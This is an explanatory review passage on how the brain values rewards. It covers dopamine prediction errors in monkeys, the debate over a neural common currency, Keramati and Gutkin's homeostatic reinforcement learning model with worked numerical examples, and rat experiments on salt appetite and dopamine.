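If the brain learns from a single measure of reward, its teaching signal should depend only on how much a reward is worth, not on what it consists of. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, tested this in two monkeys. Each of six pictures predicted a type of juice (blackcurrant, a second juice, or an even gamble between them) and an amount (0.45 ml for certain, or an even gamble between 0.3 and 0.6 ml). The average amount was always 0.45 ml, so the pictures could differ in value only because of the monkey's preferences for juice or risk.

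Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant juice, and one also favored risky rewards. Their choices were transitive in all 20 sets of three pictures, though only 15 sets for one monkey and 14 for the other passed a stricter test of how strong the preferences were. The experimenters then measured the value of each picture by finding the amount of blackcurrant juice that the monkey liked equally well.

They recorded from 80 dopamine neurons while showing the pictures one at a time, and analysed the 77 that responded to unexpected reward. Pictures worth more than average made the neurons fire faster, and pictures worth less slowed them down. Pictures worth the same produced indistinguishable responses even when they promised different rewards. Responses had a statistically significant relation to value in two thirds of the neurons. Across the whole sample, value explained 27 per cent of the variation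 in responses in one monkey and 28 per cent in the other. The rest could reflect noise or other influences.

This method averages over many choices, although an animal's valuation may shift from moment to moment. To address this weakness, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys for several years to bid for juice in a kind of auction in which an inaccurate bid leaves the bidder worse off. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids.

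Based on such results, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* proposes that the dopamine response is the key component of a mechanism by which animals maximize subjective reward. But all six pictures in the main experiment by Lak and colleagues signalled drinks. They also compared juice with banana, but in only one monkey. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out that this comparison included only 19 neurons. When they reanalysed those neurons, they found that some responded more to food and others more to juice, in addition to responding to value. The sample is too small to settle anything, but the claim of a single reward depends on comparing food with drink.

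### Food, money and faces in the scanner

Brain imaging let researchers test a much wider range of goods in people. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed the evidence for a neural common currency. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobe) and the ventral striatum (deep in the brain) rises with the value of what a person sees. This holds for goods as different as food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. The activity also predicts the rates at which people trade one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions the idea of a common currency, also reports that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

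Food and money can activate the same brain area without being valued on the same scale. Each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the two could activate different cells that lie side by side. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* mentions two studies that looked beyond location and used the pattern of activity for one category of goods to predict people's values or preferences in another. But it adds that these studies used only rewards, and a better reward also attracts more attention and arouses more emotion. The pattern might therefore reflect how much an item matters to someone rather than how good it is, so such experiments need punishments as well.

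The value signal also appears in different places in imaging and in recordings from monkeys. Scans often show it nearer the middle of the brain, in areas with few connections to the region where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded single neurons. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call the discrepancy puzzling and suggest that species differences or distortion in the scans may contribute to it.

### The case against stored values

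Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that activity in these regions correlates with value, but doubt that the brain normally calculates value in order to choose. They use "value" to mean a number that each item has independently, on one scale for all goods, before any comparison.

They object first that the evidence is close to circular. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement. Telling a value neuron from a preference neuron would require a case in which value and preference differ, but experimenters cannot recognize such a case without an independent measure of value. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* offers a partial answer. Monkeys and people tend to favour the second of two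 options shown in sequence. Their choices alone cannot show whether coming second makes an option more valuable or biases a later step, but the activity of offer value cells could. That would be real progress, although researchers originally identified those cells from choices.

Hayden and Niv also suspect that some apparent value neurons encode which item is on offer. With only three or four items in an experiment, some of these neurons will happen to fire most for the best item and others for the worst. As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice. Neurons that encode value should respond to it as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had done this. The indifference-curve experiment comes fairly close, because bundles with different amounts of two juices produced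 similar signals when the monkeys liked them equally, but it did not test whether values add up.

They propose instead that animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an actor-critic model, one component (the critic) learns how much reward to expect in a situation overall, and another (the actor) learns which action to take. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that chooses at random expects 2.25 drops on average. The third action then produces an error of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while the first produces −1.25 and becomes less likely. As the animal improves, its expectation rises towards 3. It may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the actor. Those weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

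Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two sometimes-rewarding options was better, and did the same for two sometimes-punishing options. When later asked to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. That makes sense if they had learned "choose this, avoid that" within each pair. The result rules out a learner that stores each option's true average payoff, though perhaps not one that stores values relative to the other option in the pair.

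Sripada replies that an actor-critic model still uses a common currency, but uses it during learning rather than at the moment of choice. The errors that train the actor are computed from rewards already on one scale. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning models presuppose this kind of common reward. Sripada concedes that people who use a rule of thumb, such as comparing flats on price alone, do not choose directly by overall value, though learned values may have led them to adopt the rule.

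Sripada goes further and says that all reinforcement learning algorithms use a common currency, and that evidence of reinforcement learning in the brain is therefore evidence for a common currency. As a claim about learning, this overlooks agents that learn from several rewards separately.

### One scale from several rewards

The model that Millidge and colleagues propose is a modular agent of this kind, and it weights each learner's value by the current need:

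total value = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the food learner's value and V₂ the water learner's, and each m is the weight of the corresponding need.

Suppose one path brings 2 units of food at once and 1 unit of water a step later. The animal is thirsty, so food has a weight of 1 and water a weight of 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. The food learner values the path at 2 and the water learner values it at 0.9, for a weighted total of 2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.7. An agent with a single reward would receive 2 and then 3, and would learn the same value, 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. The totals agree for any sequence of rewards as long as the weights stay the same, because needs and time steps can be summed in either order.

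A neuron that followed the total would look the same in both agents. Chosen value cells, the rats' trade between sugar and current, and the exchange rates in brain scans therefore support a common scale at the moment of choice, but they do not show that the animal learned from one reward. The actor-critic model learns from one reward but has no scale of option values when it chooses, so evidence that an animal learned from one reward would not show that it chooses on a common scale either.

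An agent with one learner and an agent with several would behave differently if the weights changed. Suppose a second path brings 3 units of food and no water. While thirsty, both agents prefer the first path, by 4.7 to 3. If a long drink then lowers the weight of water to 0.5, the agent with several learners recalculates the first path's value as 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.45 and immediately switches to the second. The agent with one learner has stored only the total of 4.7, not how much of it came from water. It has to try the first path again to learn that its value has fallen, unless it had already learned what each path is worth when it is not thirsty.

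## 2011 to 2014: homeostatic reinforcement learning

In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin proposed a model that calculates the value of food and water from the state of the animal's body, and in 2014 they extended it and applied it to several older experiments. The model revives Hull's idea that reward is the relief of a need, but replaces his general drive with a formula and his law of habit with reinforcement learning. Most later work on homeostatic reinforcement learning builds on it.

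### From the body to a reward

The model describes the body by a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each regulated variable, such as glucose, water or temperature. A second list, H* = (h₁*, h₂*, …), holds the set points. The drive D depends on how far apart the two lists are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The drive is the mth root of the sum of the deviations' sizes, each raised to the power n. (This m is unrelated to the need weights in Millidge and colleagues' model.) If n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance between the body's state and its ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin instead require n > m > 1. Some later papers swap the letters. For example, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) uses m for the power and so writes the condition as m > n > 1.

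Eating or drinking adds an amount K to the body's state, so H becomes H + K. The reward is the fall in drive that results:

r = D(before) − D(after) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that n = 4, m = 2, and food and water are the only needs. If an animal is three units short of food and its water is at the set point, its drive is √(3⁴) = 9. One unit of food lowers the drive to √(2⁴) = 4, so the reward is 5. If the animal is also three units short of water, the same unit of food lowers the drive only from √(81 + 81) = 12.7 to √(16 + 81) = 9.8, which gives a reward of about 2.9.

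| One more unit of food | Reward with water at its set point | Reward with water three units short |
|---|---|---|
| Food deficit falls from 3 to 2 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Food deficit falls from 2 to 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Food deficit falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Food overshoots its set point by 1 | −1 | −0.06 |

An animal that is one unit short of food and three units short of water would get a reward of 0.06 from a unit of food and 4.9 from a unit of water. It therefore chooses the water, although the model has no rule that ranks thirst above hunger.

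### What the two exponents do

When n > m > 1, the reward has four properties that Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain. A larger dose is more rewarding, as long as it doesn't take the body past its set point. The same dose is more rewarding to a more deprived animal. Relieving only one need is less rewarding when the animal also has another. Each extra unit is less rewarding than the one before, which makes the agent averse to risk.

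Experimental evidence supports each of these. When an experimenter keeps raising the number of lever presses required for a reward, rats keep pressing for longer if the reward is bigger or if they are hungrier. A shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Any drive that shrinks as the body nears its set point has the first property. When only one need is out of balance, the effect of deprivation and the aversion to risk both depend on n > m, which makes drive rise more and more steeply with deviation. The interaction between needs depends on m > 1. If m is 1, the drive is a sum with one term for each need, so with n = 4, cutting a food deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65 however thirsty the animal is. If n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary distance from the set point, and thirst still reduces the reward from food. But when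 water is at its set point, each unit of food gives a reward of 1, whether the animal is starving or nearly full.

These four properties depend on the values chosen for two adjustable parameters, and other values would have produced animals that behave differently. The idea of drive reduction alone therefore doesn't predict them. Fitting all four with one short formula is a more modest achievement.

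The formula also predicts that reward rises with dose only until the dose meets the animal's need, and then falls. Earlier models did not predict this, because they multiplied the size of a reward by the level of deprivation, so doubling the dose always doubled the reward. For an animal two units short of food, with n = 4 and m = 2 again, doses of one to five units give rewards of 3, 4, 3, 0 and −5. An experimenter could look for this rise and fall, although an animal free to stop eating would rarely show it.

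Some evidence already counts against the simplest version of the model. If a trial's worth of food and a trial's worth of water relieve their needs equally, an agent that is equally hungry and thirsty should eat once, drink once because thirst is now the greater need, and keep alternating. Richman and colleagues' mice instead made long runs of the same choice. The model can accommodate these runs with a penalty for switching, but that would be an addition to the theory.

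The aversion to risk is also too general. Consider a small bird at dusk that will die overnight unless it finds two units of food. It can have one unit for certain or an even chance of two. The certain unit gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, while the gamble gives 4 half the time, or 2 on average. The certain unit is therefore the better choice under the model, but a bird that takes it dies. The gamble is the better choice under a calculation in expected offspring, of the kind McNamara and Houston proposed. The results differ because the drive function doesn't include the point at which an animal dies. Keramati and Gutkin do suggest that more general drive functions might explain why attitudes to risk differ between gains and losses.

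### Why maximizing reward keeps the body stable

The main theoretical result is that an agent which maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, given what it can do. The proof takes a few lines. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next. D₁, for example, appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

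sum of rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting drive. If γ is less than 1, it can therefore increase the left side only by reducing the bracket on the right, which is the discounted sum of all later drives.

Suppose an animal with a drive of 4 can return to its set point in two steps by any of three routes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the first route the drive falls to 1 and then to 0, so the rewards are 3 and 1 and the discounted sum is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. On the second the drive falls to 3 and then to 0, for a sum of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. On the third the drive rises to 40 before it returns to 0, for a sum of −36 + 0.9 × 40 = 0. The sum is highest on the first route and lowest on the third, which takes the animal dangerously far from its set point.

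Without discounting (γ = 1), the three routes all earn 4, because the intermediate drives cancel and the sum is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent could then let its temperature soar without losing reward, provided it cooled down later. The difference between routes is also small when γ is slightly below 1. At 0.99, the first route earns 3.99 and the dangerous one 3.6.

Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable, and offered this as a reason why animals discount. A reviewer for *eLife*, which published the 2014 paper, objected that this need arises only in the model, because a real animal whose temperature reaches 45°C can't come back down. The reviewer thought it more likely that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin then withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. The reviewer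 seems to be right that the need comes from the model. It arises because the model defines reward as a change in drive. An agent penalized for its drive at every step would prefer the safer route even without discounting, at least over a fixed period.

The 2014 proof compares only paths that end at the set point. A path that stops elsewhere leaves an extra term for the final drive, though this term vanishes if the path continues forever and the drive stays bounded. A more serious limitation, which Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), is that the original model's internal state stays fixed when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its set point could stop acting for good. They gave the agent a body that changes continuously and must be kept in balance. The equivalence still holds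 in this setting. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), the value of a policy is the present drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted total of later drive. For γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version.

One reviewer also objected that Keramati and Gutkin assume what they claim to prove, since they define reward as movement towards the set point. The objection is fair if the proof is supposed to be about animals. The algebra shows that any learner given this reward will regulate its body if it learns well enough. Only experiments can show whether animals have such a reward.

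### The connection with reward shaping

Computer scientists had already studied rewards of nearly this form. A designer can speed up learning by paying an agent for progress towards its goal, but careless payments may distract the agent from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of payment that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds the following to the ordinary reward at each step:

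γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is potential-based reward shaping, and it does not change the best policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each state). Any other added reward may change the best policy in some environment.

Now let the potential be minus the drive, so that it is highest at the set point. The shaping payment becomes D(before) − γD(after), and the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

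D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is the shaping term, which has no effect on the best policy. The rest is a penalty proportional to the drive that remains after the step. An agent that learns from drive reduction therefore has the same best policy as one that is penalized for being hungry, thirsty or cold. If γ is 1, the penalty disappears and only the shaping term is left, which is another way to see why the equivalence fails without discounting.

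Two rewards with the same best policy can still differ in how well an agent learns from them. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards in agents with simulated bodies, and the one based on the difference of drives performed best. This gives engineers a reason to reward changes in drive rather than drive itself. More speculatively, it may also suggest why a brain would do so.

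### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals act before they need anything. An animal that hears a signal that cold is coming may start to shiver while still warm, which raises its temperature above normal and increases its drive. Maximizing a discounted sum of rewards can explain this behavior, because a small deviation now may prevent a larger one later.

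In the 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin analyze a case in which an animal warms itself, the cold then lowers its temperature, and finally its temperature returns to normal. Suppose the cold lowers it by 2 degrees, drive is the square of the deviation and γ is 0.9. If the animal does nothing in advance, its rewards are 0, −4 and 4, and their discounted sum is −3.6 + 3.24 = −0.36. If it warms itself by 1 degree, it is first 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, so its rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and their discounted sum is −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. Warming by the full 2 degrees gives −0.4. The best amount of warming is about 0.95 degrees, and it approaches half the expected drop as γ approaches 1.

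This result depends on the exponents too. If drive were the size of the deviation, as it is for a single variable when n = m, doing nothing would score −0.18 and warming by a degree −0.19, so the animal would do best to wait for the cold.

The 2014 paper applies the same reasoning to alcohol, which lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. After four days without ethanol this response had weakened, and the next injection cooled them more.

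In the simulation, an agent that perceived the cue could either start a warming response or do nothing. Either way, ethanol followed an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over 24 hours, and the results were averaged over 500 simulated agents. Over time, the agents chose the warming response more often, which reduced the ethanol's effect on their temperature, but they overheated when the ethanol stopped.

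Keramati and Gutkin told the reviewers that they had set the free parameters using the eight training days, then used the same values to predict the later days. That is a better test than fitting all the data at once. But they also gave the simulated agent a ready-made response that counteracts ethanol, so the simulation explains how a rat might learn when to use such a response but does not explain how the rat came to have it.

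Keramati and Gutkin use the model to predict that animals can learn arbitrary actions, as well as use reflexes, to counter a disturbance they expect. For example, an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth at a signal that cold is coming. In some other theories of anticipation, a predicted disturbance can trigger only reflexes.

### Taste as an estimate of relief

Drive reduction in its original form could not explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin's answer is that the brain doesn't wait for the body to change. Taste and other sensations provide an estimate of how much a mouthful will relieve a need, and the reward depends on that estimate, written K̂:

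r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true amount K. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal three units short of water that drinks one unit gets a reward of 5 long before the water reaches its blood. If the unit goes through a tube into the stomach, K̂ is 0 and so is the reward, but the deficit still falls to 2. So water can satisfy an animal without teaching it anything. The early reward also fits the timing of dopamine responses, which come immediately after unexpected food.

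In the simulation of the key-pecking experiment, the agents began with a water level of 0 and a set point of 50, and they behaved much as the animals had. In the model, learning caused the rise in pecking at the new key among those that could drink, and satiety caused the fall. Keramati and Gutkin set the parameters from this experiment and then simulated the test in which animals got different proportions of their water by mouth and through the tube. Agents that got half of each unit through the tube stopped after the same total amount as agents that drank it all, just as the animals had. They also pecked more slowly, because each peck seemed to bring only half a unit. The model therefore predicts that animals become sated sooner when more of their water comes by mouth.

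The explanation depends mostly on the assumption that K̂ is accurate for water in the mouth and zero for water in the stomach. That assumption is plausible, but the main reason for making it is the same experiment it explains.

For saccharin, the estimate K̂ is positive but K is zero, so a hungry animal gets a reward each time and stays just as hungry. Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to come from both learning and evolution. The reward should fade without nourishment if the estimate is learned, but not if it is inherited and fixed. The rats kept running for saccharin and clay, which suggests a fixed estimate, but Beeler and colleagues found a weaker effect for taste without nutrition, which suggests some learning. The theory has no rule for how K̂ changes, so it can accommodate either result.

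The equivalence proof also depends on this estimate, because maximizing reward keeps the body stable only if K̂ is right on average. If K̂ is consistently too high or too low, an agent can regulate its body around the wrong level.

Overeating raises a related problem, and editors at *eLife* asked how a theory of stability could explain obesity and drug-taking. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food:

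r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Simulated agents that started 50 units short of food ate ordinary food until they reached their set point, but with the tastier food they settled at a higher level. If drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, a taste bonus of T on food that supplies K units per bite has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 2 with K = 1 raises it by one unit. This describes overeating well, but the bonus is a second source of reward that has nothing to do with drive. If theorists can add such terms freely, the claim that reward is drive reduction loses much of its content.

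### Risk, extreme states and free parameters

Two other simulations are weaker tests of the model than they seem. In the first, an agent chose between two compartments. One supplied two units of energy on every trial, and the other supplied eight units with probability 0.25. Both averaged two units per trial, the same amount the agent used, and the agent started at its set point. It learned to prefer the reliable compartment.

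This result depends little on the exponents. In the reliable compartment, the agent stays at its set point. In the risky one, it ends up either two units short or six units over after one trial, and both are worse under any drive function with its minimum at the set point. The exponents matter more if the agent starts ten units short of food. If drive is the square of the deviation, the expected drive after one trial is 100 in the reliable compartment and 0.75 × 144 + 0.25 × 16 = 112 in the risky one. If drive is the size of the deviation, the expected drive is 10 in both, and the agent has no preference.

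The other simulation addressed the reviewer's point about a temperature of 45°C, that an animal can't learn an extreme state is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of which direction was better, and let it move one unit up or down on each trial. Over a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each run for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units.

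The agents avoided extremes because the extremes were many steps away. An agent that chooses at random has about one chance in a thousand of moving in the same direction ten times in a row, and whenever it turns back it meets states where it has already learned that moving outwards is punishing. Similar limits appeared with other exponents and even without discounting, although those runs started at the set point. The result is therefore robust, but it depends little on the particular drive function or the equivalence proof. It also applies only to dangers that an animal approaches in small steps, and not to a poisonous berry or a fall through ice, where the animal has no chance to turn back.

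The reviewers worried more generally that the quantitative results came from fine-tuning free parameters. Keramati and Gutkin answered that the values differed between simulations partly because the experiments used different species (rats and pigeons), and that the main patterns held for a wide range of values. This is clearly true of the avoidance of extremes. But as the shivering example shows, some results hold only if n is greater than m, and no experiment had measured either exponent independently.

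The 2014 paper makes several new predictions, which would be more persuasive than further fits. One concerns a lever that delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour and then only 0.125 grams. A thermostat-like controller, which presses whenever the level falls below the set point, would switch at once from a low steady rate to a high one. The homeostatic learner still expects a full gram from its first press for the smaller dose, so that press leaves it short of its set point. It then presses in a rapid burst to make up the difference before settling to a steady rate.

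### One reward from many variables

Both sides of the argument about scalar reward can use Keramati and Gutkin's model. The agent receives a single number at each step and maximizes the discounted sum of these numbers, as the standard theory requires. The drive function is a nonlinear scalarization, so it avoids the limitations of a weighted sum. If animals work like this, their many needs are not an objection to scalar reward, though critics dispute whether one number can adequately represent needs that have limits.

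Although the reward is a single number, the reward for food depends on the current levels of food, water and every other bodily variable, so a learner that stores values must store them for each combination of levels. Five needs with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations for every location the agent can be in. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that this makes learning practically impossible without some way to exploit the structure of the problem.

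They suggest that habits avoid the difficulty with a crude shortcut. When the animal's state changes, it multiplies all its stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old. Hunger would then energize habits of seeking water as well as food, much as Hull's general drive did. The shortcut is inaccurate even for a single need. With n = 4 and m = 2, doubling a food deficit quadruples the drive but only about doubles the worth of a small bite. A planning system could do better by predicting an action's outcome and calculating that outcome's worth from current needs, but it would have to distinguish food from water.

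Whether the reward can be divided among separate learners depends on m. If m is 1, the drive is a sum of one term per need, so a food learner could calculate its share of the reward from hunger alone, and a water learner could do the same from thirst. Their rewards would add up exactly to the single reward. If m is greater than 1, the reward for food also depends on thirst, so a food learner with information only about hunger could not calculate it. An interaction between needs is not by itself good evidence for a single reward, because thirst could also suppress feeding at the moment of choice, after separate learners had learned about food and water, as egg laying suppresses feeding in the sea slug. An experiment would have to show that thirst changes what an animal learns about food, and not only whether it eats.

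The model also takes the variables and their set points as given. Keramati and Gutkin propose that evolution fixed them, along with the exponents. On their account, a species that has settled into its way of life occupies each bodily state with a probability proportional to e^(−D), so the more common a state is, the lower its drive. If drive is the square of the deviation, a state two units from the set point would be about 2 per cent as likely as the set point itself. In principle this ties the drive function to something observable, the frequency of each state, but it doesn't explain why some states became more common than others. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that the parameters are not arbitrary, because an agent stops working if certain variables go too far. This restricts the choice of variables and their safe limits, but many different drive functions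 would be compatible with the same limits.

There is independent evidence of a set point for some variables. In their reply to the reviewers, Keramati and Gutkin describe heat-sensitive neurons in the hypothalamus whose effects on heating and cooling balance at a body temperature of about 37°C. There is no comparable evidence for company or novelty, and they limit the theory to rewards with a regulatory system behind them. Yoshida and colleagues go further and report proposals to treat even financial goals as set points. The choice of set point matters because *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) found that changing it alone, in an unchanged environment, could abruptly switch an agent's best strategy. A theorist who infers set points from behaviour can therefore fit the same model to very different animals.

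## 2013 to 2025: how bodily needs change reward in the brain

A rat short of salt will eagerly drink a salty solution that would normally disgust it. Since 2013, neuroscientists have used this reversal, along with ordinary hunger and thirst, to find out where in the brain bodily needs affect reward. An animal could learn about each need separately if the needs stay separate in the reward system, but if they merge before reaching it, the system has only one number and no information about which need it came from.

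### A lever that predicted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the chamber walls. One lever appeared with a sound just before a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

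After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state new to these animals. The next day they presented the levers without the solutions. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever much as before and ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. Several days later, when their salt balance had recovered, the salt lever no longer attracted them.

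A learner that stores a single value for each lever could not do this. Suppose each squirt of salt is worth −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the value of the salt lever is very close to −1. It is still the same when the lever first appears in the new state, so the rat should turn away. Presenting the lever without salt would gradually raise the value, to about −0.35 after ten presentations, but never above zero. Storing a separate value for each level of salt in the body would not help either, because no rat had seen the lever while short of salt.

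The rats must instead have remembered that the lever predicted a very salty taste, and valued that taste according to their current need. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function can give this value. With the exponents used earlier (n = 4 and m = 2), one unit of salt is worth −1 to an animal at its set point and 5 to an animal three units short. But the animal has to apply the function to the remembered taste, because if it had stored only the rewards it received in training, it would still avoid the lever.

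Robinson and Berridge explain the change with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the pull of a cue depends on

r + log κ

Here r is the value learned in the past and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's reward system. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and κ rises to 10, r + log κ is about 1.3 (using natural logarithms) and the cue becomes attractive. However, a single κ for all cues would also have made the third lever attractive, since its value would have risen from 0 to 2.3. The equation therefore needs a different κ for each kind of outcome, and the brain needs a record of which outcome each cue predicts. Robinson and Berridge accept that the brain needs this record, and say that the rats relied on a memory of the taste itself.

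The result may not apply to everything an animal learns. In some earlier experiments, rats that were short of salt for the first time repeated actions that had previously brought them salt only after tasting it again in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue, such as the lever, explains the different result. Rats also have an inborn appetite for salt, and they may be less flexible about rewards whose value they have to learn.

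The experiment rules out a learner that stores only totals, but it does not show that the brain has several rewards. A modular agent could pass the test by keeping a separate prediction for salt and changing the weight of that prediction. An agent with a single reward could also pass if it predicted the taste and then calculated the reward from its current internal state.

### Dopamine's response to salt and water

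The dopamine response to salt also depends on whether the animal is short of it. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018), in *Parallels and Overlap*, describe experiments from Roitman's laboratory on rats that had never tasted strong salt solution. When the experimenters squirted some into the rats' mouths, dopamine rose quickly in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of midbrain dopamine neurons, but only in rats short of salt. It did not rise in rats with a normal salt balance or in rats that had recovered from a shortage.

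Dopamine responses to a cue for salt were less flexible. Rats that had learned about the cue while short of salt showed a strong dopamine response to it when tested in the same state, but none when tested with a normal salt balance. Rats that had learned about it with a normal balance showed no response even when later short of salt. This last result is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Robinson and Berridge's rats, which had a similar history but were attracted to the lever at once. Differences in procedure might explain the conflict. If they don't, a rat can come to want a cue without the rapid burst of dopamine that normally accompanies wanting.

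Another experiment, reported in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), supports the second possibility. The experimenters recorded dopamine neurons in six rats. After a tone, the rats got sugar solution on three trials in four and salt solution on the rest. When the rats had a normal salt balance, the neurons' activity rose for sugar and fell below its resting level for salt. When the rats were short of salt, the neurons responded more to salt than to sugar, so dopamine neurons respond to the changed value of salt. But blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens of other rats did not change their appetite for salt, which suggests that the appetite does not depend on dopamine in that region.

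In the same recordings, the response to sugar was somewhat smaller when the rats were short of salt, although they licked for sugar just as much. An agent with a single reward could show this drop because the same tone came before both solutions. When the rats needed salt, the tone predicted a better outcome on average, so sugar exceeded the prediction by less. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function would also produce a smaller response, because a large unmet need reduces the reward from relieving another. A separate learner for sugar, with no information about salt, would not show the drop. This is modest evidence for a combined signal, because the drop was small and statistically significant only in the comparison over time.

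*Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (2025) extends the finding to mice and to water. Activity in the dopamine pathway reflected a positive or negative value for both water and salt, depending on the animal's internal state.

Need also changes the dopamine response to a cue for water. In *Thirst recruits phasic dopamine signaling through subfornical organ neurons*, Hsu, Bazzino and colleagues (2020) found that thirst increased this response in rats, but hunger did not. A hormone that causes thirst had a similar effect in rats that were not short of water, but a hormone that causes hunger had no effect. They could also raise or lower the response by changing the activity of neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that detects dehydration. The changes in dopamine predicted changes in the rats' behaviour.

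Filling up on one food can change dopamine responses to that food and to another in different ways. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just had, and after they had filled up on food, it rose for the sugar solution. A general decline in appetite would have reduced both responses.

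### A model that learns what a taste is worth

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, tested whether homeostatic reinforcement learning could reproduce the dopamine responses to salt. They also filled a gap in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which had no rule for how an animal revises its estimate of the relief that a taste will bring. In the new model, the estimate K̂ starts at an inborn value and changes after each drink:

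new K̂ = K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

K is the drink's true effect on the body and ε is the learning rate. The rule matters for lithium chloride, which tastes like ordinary salt to a rat but supplies no sodium. Rats short of salt drink sodium chloride and lithium chloride about equally and mostly avoid potassium chloride. If a simulated rat drinks equal amounts of the sodium and lithium solutions, and each sodium drink is worth 0.38 units, its shared estimate for the two salts settles at about 0.19 because half of the drinks bring no relief.

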